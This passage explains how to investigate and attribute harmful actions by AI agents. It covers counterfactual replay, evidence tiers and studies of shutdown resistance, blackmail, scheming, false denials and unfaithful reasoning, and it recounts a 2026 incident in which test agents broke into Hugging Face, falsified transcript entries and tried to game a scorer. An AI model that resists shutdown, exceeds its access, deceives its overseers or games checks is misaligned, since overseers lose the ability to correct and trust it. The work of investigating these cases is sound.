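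The number of groups to test also grows quickly. Ten agents form 1,023 possible groups, and replaying each one 50 times would take more than 51,000 runs, which is why CAR samples the orders at random. If a language model judges whether each outcome was bad, its inconsistency adds more noise. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a judging model sometimes gave different scores to identical responses. For Mr Okafor's record, the investigator can avoid this by checking whether the wrong address went into the database.

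In a small system, listing the replay results may be clearer than reducing them to one number. For example, one sentence can give the full result: "Removing A and B together prevents the harm, but removing either alone does not."

### What each tier of evidence permits

Sardianos and colleagues limit what an investigator may claim according to the evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted use |
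|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story from reading the record | Suggest hypotheses |
| E1 | A sealed record from one recorder, with proof that nobody changed it and no entry is missing | Describe what the record contains and advise on repairs |
| E2 | E1 plus counterfactual replay, with the margin of error and the extent of the search | Claim that something caused the harm |
| E3 | E2 plus agreement from independent recorders in other organisations | Name a responsible person or organisation |

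The highest tier a company can reach depends on what it prepared before the incident. With only ordinary logs, it stays at E0 however hard its investigators work. E1 and E2 require the capture points and determinism capsules, and E3 requires standing agreements with other organisations.

Under these strict rules, Ana's employer could not name her, or anyone else, as responsible based on its own records alone. Sardianos and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that easily collected E1 evidence will be the most common kind, and that using it to accuse a named party leads investigations to confident but wrong conclusions. The tiers are a research proposal, and courts have their own rules of evidence. A company can still act early, because restricting a suspect agent for a week requires only a reasonable suspicion, which E0 can supply.

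An investigator who finds no cause at E2 has to state how far the search went. If the replays held at most two agents fixed at a time, the investigator can report only that no cause turned up within that limit, which doesn't clear anyone.

### Replays that differ from the original run

If another firm hosts the model, that firm may have updated it in the three weeks before Mr Okafor complained. The investigator would then be testing a different model from the one that handled Ana's request. Sardianos and colleagues recommend giving up the E2 claim in that case. They regard the question of when a replay is valid as the largest gap in their proposal.

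Even an unchanged model can answer the same input differently. Shah explains that hosted models give varying results even with their randomness set to zero, because the provider processes requests in batches of different sizes and the rounding errors differ. A model that runs on the company's own machine, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, can reproduce its answers exactly. Du and Chen got exact repeats only when they ran replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server.

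Without the original random seed, the investigator may find that replays rarely reproduce the harm. Perhaps the agents enter the wrong address only once in 20 attempts and Mr Okafor was unlucky. Accurate replays would then reproduce the harm in about 5% of runs, and no input could show an effect above 0.05. But the rate could also be low because the replays lack something important from the original run, and the investigator can't tell from the rate alone which explanation is correct.

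Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that a replay can seem accurate when it isn't. They used a simple program in place of a model, with tools that failed at random, and saved snapshots of 24 mid-run states. When they restored five copies of each snapshot with the same seed, the copies agreed with each other in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the snapshots left out the position of the random-number generator. When the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final results were the same throughout, so an investigator who checked only the outcome would have missed the error.

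Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every causal claim to come with a measurement of how often an unedited replay matches the original run. Shah intends CAR to report how often replayed actions match the original ones, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that Shah's paper gives no figure. They also found no such measurement for the other replay methods they reviewed.

### Formal scores and human blame

The formal definition of cause can affect how much responsibility each agent is assigned. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) had simulated agents play a card game and corrected two flaws in a standard definition. The maximum total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to assign them. Nobody has calibrated the synergy residual against known cases, so an investigator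 can't yet tell whether a residual of 0.6 is high.

People don't assign blame by these formulas. Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements, so their system reports evidence and scores but no verdict. In Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI. About 36% put some of the blame on the AI system itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the person who had used the system in 27% to 73% of the affected judgements, depending on how the researchers counted. The equivalent in Ana's company would be blaming her or Mr Okafor for what the agents did.

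The gap exists partly because causing harm is different from being responsible for it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes responsibility proportional to a party's causal effect, but only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Its formula has the same problem with duplicates as single removal. If different suppliers made search agents A and B, removing either supplier's agent has no effect, so the formula assigns no responsibility to either supplier and all of it to institutions such as regulators. If one supplier made both, removing its agents prevents the harm, so the supplier can be fully responsible.

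Du and Chen consider an agent culpable only if it breached a duty as well as helped cause the harm. They show that dishonest agents can arrange events so that an innocent agent's message becomes a real cause of the harm, and an accurate replay will then find that the message was necessary. They classify the innocent agent as involved but not culpable, because it breached no duty. But when they kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

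A company therefore has to write down each agent's duties before anything goes wrong. Ana's employer could have required its search agents to send only addresses that appear in the customer's latest message. If the address wasn't there, the investigator could then have found both A and B in breach, even though removing only one of them would have changed nothing.

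## Fault, hijacking or the agent's own aims

Suppose the records at Ana's company establish that the support agent changed Mr Okafor's email address. The delegation record names the agent, the tool-call log matches the database history, and nobody stole a key. The investigator still has to find out why the agent entered the wrong address.

### What counts as a control incident

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The definition is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. That excludes the actions of hijacked agents, and a footnote also excludes those of a model that somebody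 deliberately backdoored by building in hidden misbehaviour.

A company therefore has to do much of the attribution before it can call an event a control incident. If Mr Okafor's message might have contained a planted instruction, the company can't be sure that the 14:02 change was a control incident. Calling it a "near-miss" wouldn't help, because the agencies use that term for events that foreseeably could have become control incidents but didn't. The label matters in practice because the agencies tell organisations to prepare severity scores, drills and reporting measures for control incidents.

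The definition doesn't depend on motive, however, so a copying error and a deliberate diversion both count as uninstructed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by researchers who investigate models' motives, separates the two by what the model knew. An action was misaligned if the model took it knowing that it violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm.

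### Evidence for each explanation

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | How that evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | The outside text contains a line addressed to the agent, and the harm stops when the investigator removes that line | The agent may have had another reason to act, and used the line as an excuse |
| Ambiguous task | The harm stops when the investigator rewords the request and changes nothing else | An agent with aims of its own may still obey a clear order |
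| Software error | The tool call contains the right value but the database stores a wrong one, or the prompt lacks text it should contain | A bug may have given the agent an opportunity without causing its choice |
| The agent's own aims | The conduct recurs after the investigator removes the other causes, and varies with something the suspected aim would make important | An unknown source of confusion could also persist |

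The investigator should write down what each explanation predicts before running a test, because an account of motive that fits opposite outcomes can't help choose between explanations. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay on explaining AI behaviour, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that crosses an authorisation boundary. Someone could say that finishing the task mattered more to the agent than the boundary. If the agent had stopped, the same person could have said that it understood the boundary and decided to respect it.

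### Testing the 14:02 change

In this version of the incident, according to the agent's standing instructions, the company scores it on the number of open complaints. Mr Okafor has complained four times, and none of his messages contains the address on his record.

The investigator first tests the software by running the recorded tool call on a copy of the database. The copy stores the exact address from the call, so the update tool works. The prompt also matches the stored messages, so a bug didn't insert another customer's text. These checks rule out a fault in the surrounding software, but the model may still have misread what it received.

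The investigator then uses counterfactual replay, with 100 runs of each version. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above unless it says otherwise, and all the results are invented:

| Version of the episode | Runs with a wrong address |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 40 |
| Plain message with the right address in place of Mr Okafor's, and the agent's memory emptied | 38 |
| Ana's request reworded to say "copy the address exactly, or ask me" | 24 |
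| Complaint history replaced with a service history of the same length | 1 |
| Complaint history restored, but the score removed from the standing instructions | 2 |

Replacing the message and emptying the memory made almost no difference, which is strong evidence against a planted instruction in either place. These tests don't rule out a backdoor in the model itself, because the same model runs in every replay. Testing another model might show that the behaviour is specific to this one, but not how the model acquired it.

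The number of wrong addresses fell from 38 to 24 with the clearer request, which is probably too large a drop to be chance. Ambiguity therefore seems to have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. The drop doesn't prove that the agent misunderstood Ana's original request, since a stricter order could also restrain an agent that had understood her.

Replacing the complaint history nearly eliminated the wrong addresses. The replacement had the same length, so the investigator can rule out that a long history distracted the model. Restoring the complaints and removing the score had almost the same effect. An agent that diverted email to protect its score would produce this pattern. But the score may instead have made the agent study the complaint file, where it picked up a case handler's address by mistake.

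To test that possibility, the investigator gives a fresh copy of the model the same file and message, without the score, and asks which address belongs to Mr Okafor. It answers correctly 100 times out of 100, so the model can tell the addresses apart, at least in a short session. Longer sessions may be harder. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's account of its internal use of a model built for long tasks, reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training them to remember better also kept them aligned for longer, so some apparent disregard for instructions may have been forgetting.

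The last test checks for concealment. Before saving a change, the agent can send Ana either the full address or a brief summary that would hide any error. If the agent is hiding something, it should choose the summary more often when the address is wrong. It chooses the summary equally often whether the address is right or wrong. This is only weak evidence of innocence, because the agent may have recognised the test or not understood the purpose of the choice.

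The investigator can now report that the wrong addresses depended on the complaints and the score, and that the request was also unclear. The results favour an aim of the agent's own over a planted instruction or a software bug, but they don't establish that the agent knew Ana would object. The company shares some of the blame because it gave the agent a reason to want fewer complaints, although it never told the agent to divert anyone's email.

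### Studies that changed the instructions

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises an investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) into why models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, had reported the behaviour in models solving maths problems. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version, the model learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut it down before it could submit its answers. They counted anything other than immediately requesting that problem as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around first.

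Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that conflicting instructions explained models' failure to comply with shutdown better than a survival drive did. With no advance instruction about shutdown, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When told to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When also told that this took priority over its maths task, it complied in every run, even if warned that it would be wiped and replaced. It also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had finished the task. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, complied in all of at least 500 runs under the clearer instructions.

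Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some models still resisted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then tested Palisade's wording in their own setup and found it less effective than theirs. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish a simple task, and how often they did so depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. An investigator who tries only one rewording may therefore wrongly rule out ambiguity as a cause.

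Critics of the ambiguity explanation objected that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its task is already reasoning in the way they worry about. A clear instruction can override that reasoning in one situation without removing it. The objection seems right insofar as nobody can write an explicit rule for every situation. But the experiments are evidence against a strong survival drive, and they suggest a simple fix for the task they tested.

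*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, applies similar methods to six situations where models behave in worrying ways. The researchers first read a model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then test them by changing its surroundings. Because nobody knows the true motive, the researchers look for agreement between independent experiments.

In one case, the researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to some code. The code already contained many errors, which the model had to fix before it could save its work. In 13% of runs it found a way to avoid fixing them all, and it often wrote in its reasoning that the repairs "would be a lot of work". The rate of shortcuts fell smoothly as the number of errors was reduced, as it should if laziness was the cause. If the model had thought it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes have advised against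 fixing them when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. When the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking a shortcut. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that substitute for each other, like the interchangeable search agents in the earlier replays. An edit can also change more than the investigator intended. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. Removing an instruction to consider its "ability to continue pursuing your goals" cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The instruction clearly mattered, but the rate was still high without it.

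The essay lists ten alarming behaviours that had benign explanations. It selects cases to make that point, so the list doesn't show how often alarming behaviour is benign. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests on five agents, gives a reason not to assume that it is. The tests switched suspected causes of scheming on and off, and some scheming remained when all of them were off. Adding a long-term goal sharply increased scheming in every model.

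### Asking the agent why it did it

The investigator can pause a recorded run at 14:02 and ask a copy of the agent why it is entering that address. Anthropic did this with the models that broke into real systems during hacking exercises. It also edited the recordings to see whether the models' stated beliefs affected what they did.

Claude Mythos 5's stated belief about whether its target was real had little effect on its actions. In about 11% of replays from one decision point, the model wrote that the target might be real. When Anthropic added evidence that it was real, the figure rose to 88%, but the model went outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays either way. Telling the model flatly that it was dealing with the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

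Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model each result from the original run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, while the model had clearly made that judgment in its original reasoning for about 1%. The model could recognise the evidence, but its earlier decisions seem to have biased its interpretation.

For Claude Opus 4.7, the same method pointed to a different cause. The model was reckless about permission, though it responded to clear evidence that it had none. It openly wrote that its target was a real company. It took some action against the target in about 69% of replays, and in 67% after Anthropic added further evidence that the company was real. The rate fell to about 23% when Anthropic inserted a notice that access was not permitted, and most of those actions only read information. An explicit prohibition from the operator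 reduced the rate to zero.

The models' answers also depended on how Anthropic phrased the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its initial answers that it had authorisation. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The follow-up question may have helped the model think, or it may have led the model to give the answer Anthropic seemed to want. An investigator should therefore ask in several ways and keep the exact wording.

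A denial is particularly weak evidence. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models do not confess to when asked directly. The researchers trained them not to confess, so the study shows that false denials are possible but not how common they are. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied an action. The company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

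Some self-reports are informative. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) describes models that became harmful after further training on a narrow task. These models rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings improved after researchers retrained them to behave well. An admission from the support agent would therefore deserve attention, though the investigator would still need to check it against the replays.

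### Written reasoning and internal activity

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts can give a wrong or incomplete account of its motive. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes models that exploit a loophole in a task while writing a plausible but invented account of how they solved it. In *SchemeArena*, pressure often led agents to write about scheming without acting on it, and in other runs they schemed without mentioning it. Neither suspicious nor innocent reasoning from the support agent would therefore be enough to establish whether it diverted the email on purpose.

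Written reasoning may also be getting less useful. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning. OpenAI adds that its evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests that told them to. The decrease makes the reasoning less reassuring as evidence, but doesn't show that the model hides its motives in ordinary work.

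Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity instead of its words. One of Anthropic's tools translates that activity into sentences, and another measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the first tool found signs that the model registered the environment as real. When the model described the environment as simulated, the second tool found activity associated with doubt at 11.6% of text positions, compared with 8.2% in a control.

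However, the translating tool's output can include made-up claims. It sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic says this may only describe the text the model was writing. Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more than either tool, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Ana's company would probably have to ask its supplier for any such analysis, since a firm that rents a hosted model doesn't normally have access to its internal workings.

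Investigators often use another language model to sort through transcripts, and that model can introduce bias. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) tested how a model explains the conduct of employees in short stories. The model named a competitive motive in at most 1% of its answers when the story mentioned no grudge, and in 55% to 93% when the researchers added a sentence about one. Overall, it attributed less malice than human participants did. The stories were about people, but a model that grades AI agents could well make the same mistake.

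The support agent's reasoning can also sway the grader. The Anthropic monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. The investigator should run the grader on the support agent's actions twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and examine any disagreement by hand.

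### When the motive stays unknown

Even many replays may not settle why the agent acted. Different motives can produce the same action, and the agent may not have had a single coherent motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that one part of a model drives a behaviour while another represents disapproval of it. In that case, the question of whether the support agent "really knew" that Ana would object may have no clear answer.

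A single episode can also be unrepresentative. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, which looked like good judgement. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. An investigator with only the original run would probably have judged the model too favourably.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects real incidents from public sources, instructs its AI classifier to assume an ordinary error when uncertain. This default is sensible for a list of credible scheming cases, but the count will leave out cases that nobody could resolve. The paper also predicts that ordinary incompetence will become a less plausible explanation as models improve, so the default may need to change.

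The company's first steps are the same whatever the agent's motive, but motive affects which repairs are likely to work. If an agent was confused, requiring a person's approval for certain actions may be enough. An agent that knowingly subverts controls would look for a way around that requirement, so the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, says a company should not automatically retry a task after OpenAI's monitor stops the agent. The company should preserve the relevant records, compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes already made, because the harmful action may have finished before the monitor detected it.

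Ana's employer can restrict the agent on suspicion alone, and should check the records of other customers who complained. It should also send Mr Okafor his safety notice immediately. It can tell him and the supplier that the agent entered a wrong address that nobody requested, and that the employer doesn't yet know why.

Retraining can also go ahead without a known cause. Anthropic never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning in its models, but adding more alignment exercises to their training reduced the bias in a separate test. The supplier should still keep a copy of the original model for replays.

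## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July but couldn't tell whose they were. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done but didn't know that they had attacked Hugging Face. The companies didn't discover until 20 July that they were investigating the same events.

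### Two separate investigations

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company had brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. It didn't know which model had powered the agents, but suggested that somebody might have jailbroken a hosted model (tricked it into ignoring its safety rules) or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions.

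Both possibilities assume that a person wanted to attack Hugging Face, so they leave out a developer's own test in which the agents attacked an outside company without being told to. Hugging Face may have considered more explanations than it published, but this one would have been easy to overlook without a public precedent, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the intrusion the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Investigators can't use Bayes' rule to update the probability of an explanation they haven't thought of.

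On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. As far as OpenAI knew, it was a possible victim. The date comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, gives 16 July instead.

Just after noon UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to an internal package server, which supplies agents with software. Responders traced the activity to agents that were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, when they had not yet connected the activity to Hugging Face.

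According to OpenAI, the alert came from agents' actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure, and those actions had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI therefore discovered its role partly because agents kept misbehaving after Hugging Face had shut them out. If the tests had finished on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role much later, and perhaps only from Hugging Face.

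### What connected the two incidents

OpenAI's responders had found that the agents were storing files in a user's account at another company, which the report calls Organization 1. The user's login details had leaked onto the public internet. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own intrusion. It added that its investigation had also turned up the Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's package server. Each clue had another possible explanation:

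| Clue | Another explanation for it | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | Two unrelated intruders had obtained the same credentials | Made it possible that there was only one incident |
| The Organization 1 account | Anyone who found the leaked login could have used it | Two unrelated intruders would be unlikely to pick the same stranger's account in the same few days |
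| OpenAI's hostname | An intruder had also broken into OpenAI and was sending traffic through its server | Linked the intrusion to the server that OpenAI's agents were misusing |

OpenAI found the credentials in the account, so the two weren't independent clues. The hostname was separate evidence and the only clue that pointed to OpenAI. Together, the three clues showed only that the companies were dealing with the same incident. An outsider who had taken over OpenAI's package server could have left the same clues. OpenAI had reason to doubt that explanation because its responders had already traced the activity on the server to its own tests. Transcripts later showed the agents planning and carrying out the intrusion.

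OpenAI had held relevant evidence since 10 July, when an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the package server for other agents to use. If the companies had compared technical details when they first spoke, they might have made the match three days sooner. But OpenAI was asking as a customer about its own data, so neither company had an obvious reason to bring up OpenAI's server records.

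OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

### Warnings that OpenAI misread

OpenAI describes three earlier occasions when its staff saw signs of trouble:

- **Late May:** An internal team noticed an agent taking part in a message board that agents had improvised on the package server. It also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
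- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** The package server had failed under heavy use by agents, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, put a rebuilt server in its place and reported the vulnerability to the software's maker. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

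Agents regained internet access on 8 July. When OpenAI rebuilt the server, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June.

In June, the responders identified the right actor but missed the significance of its actions. An alert about hacking is easy to dismiss when it comes from a hacking test. In July, they found a real vulnerability to repair, which may have given them a reason to stop looking. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

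Those signals were probably harder to interpret because many research workloads signed in to the package server with the same credential in the weeks before the July outage, much as the agents at Ana's company shared svc-support. Yet OpenAI had listed "insufficient attribution" among the risks its network controls were supposed to address. The shared credential can't explain the whole delay, because the June responders found the right test anyway. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads after the outage. But according to Willison, agents then found a part of the rebuilt server that required no sign-in, which helps investigators even less than a shared credential does.

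The delay also affected OpenAI, which kept running ExploitGym after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 19 July, agents gained extensive control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. If the company had made the match on 17 July, it would presumably have stopped the tests before then.

OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning more widely, and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but it comes from the company that missed the earlier warnings. An alert would have helped only if the person who received it had judged it differently from the on-call staff in June. OpenAI has addressed this by telling responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

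### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of the company's technical timeline, which runs from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face's own systems. The agents had worked from a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. While shutting them out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that sandbox and matched them with its own platform's logs.

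The agents had full administrative control of the sandbox, so nobody could rely on its logs alone. Hugging Face's platform logs provided a second record, but only of actions that reached its systems. The figure of 17,600 covers only recovered actions, and nobody has published an estimate of how many are missing.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse the logs, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its staff first tried leading commercial models through their makers' services, but the safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

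Some of the evidence was unintentionally confusing. Rob Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, explains for SANS, a security training organisation, that the events were full of agents' monologues and benchmark code. Investigators couldn't distinguish that code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence, so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

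In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described separating genuine damage from "decoy activity", which suggests that the intruder left false evidence on purpose. Lee describes an adversary that "fabricates evidence at volume, without meaning to". If both are describing the same material, Hugging Face at first mistook the by-products of a test for a deliberate plan.

The technical timeline also refers to "the agent", as if only one had been involved. Investigators who later worked with OpenAI's records counted roughly 700 agents in the attack, running on two models. Agents that work from the same sandbox and share stolen credentials can easily look like a single intruder to the victim. Hugging Face could repair its systems without knowing how many agents there were, but OpenAI had to know which models to shut down.

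Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, so the two companies' later accounts aren't fully independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hugging Face published its first disclosure before either company knew that OpenAI was involved, so that disclosure is a better guide to what a victim could establish alone.

### METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI

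Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, which they had not seen in advance.

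The investigators worked from two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and after reassembling them, the investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

The investigators received most of those transcripts only on the last visit:

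| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Not yet known |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. That is a sensible way to find the most damaging actions, but it reveals little about what else the agents were doing. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues then discovered that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, and worked out how the agents' large joint projects had developed. A final report based on only the first two visits would have missed the falsification and said much less about the projects.

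To estimate how complete the last set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI analyst search for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six, it found the agent that had probably written the message, or the script that sent it, but not the action itself. It could not trace the remaining message to any agent. The set therefore seemed to include nearly all the relevant agents but to lack parts of their work. Some of the gaps arose when an agent's working environment reset, and some transcripts apparently ended too early.

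If 93 of 100 sampled messages can be traced, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A different method suggested that resets had removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board, which is consistent with that range. Both figures cover only activity on that board, but the agents also exchanged a small amount of information elsewhere. If OpenAI had numbered the agents' actions as they happened, as HANSARD proposes, the investigators could have counted the gaps directly.

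The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to establish the general course of events, but not always to determine which of two agents acted first when they acted seconds apart.

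### AI analysts and restricted access

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), so nobody could have read them all in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to accept much of the analysis without checking it.

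GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and powered about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. They noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident they would have spotted one. It also made ordinary mistakes. A first search for deception missed the falsified entries, which were found only in follow-up work on the final visit.

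Hugging Face avoided this conflict by using GLM-5.2, which had no part in the incident. OpenAI might have found it harder to use an outside model, since sending the transcripts to another company would have exposed confidential research. It could have rechecked a sample with an open-weight model on its own machines, though perhaps less capably.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Those dates left out the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of the company's own investigation. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although it hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its key findings.

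OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR and Redwood report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note this in the text. They took no payment besides the credit. They admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

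The investigators could not query the model that powered about 95% of the agents, which was a more serious limitation for causal analysis. OpenAI had stopped using this internal research model on 25 July and placed its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in restricted storage. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented the investigators from running a counterfactual replay. Their account of the agents' motives would therefore not meet HANSARD's evidence requirements for a causal claim. Because OpenAI kept the weights, somebody could still run such tests in a properly isolated environment.

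### The agents' instructions and motives

Hugging Face inferred from its own evidence that the intruder wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many of the agents already had a way to produce the answers but believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

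An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but they suggest that Hugging Face had found from the traces on its own side a real motive, though not the most common one.

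It is harder to say whose instructions the agents were following. OpenAI had told them to solve each task through one specified vulnerability, and nobody at the company told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, so outsiders can't check its wording from that report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Agents also gave each other work. The analyst found that 25 of the 100 agents joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them a job or they were dividing up the labour. In a separate random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent.

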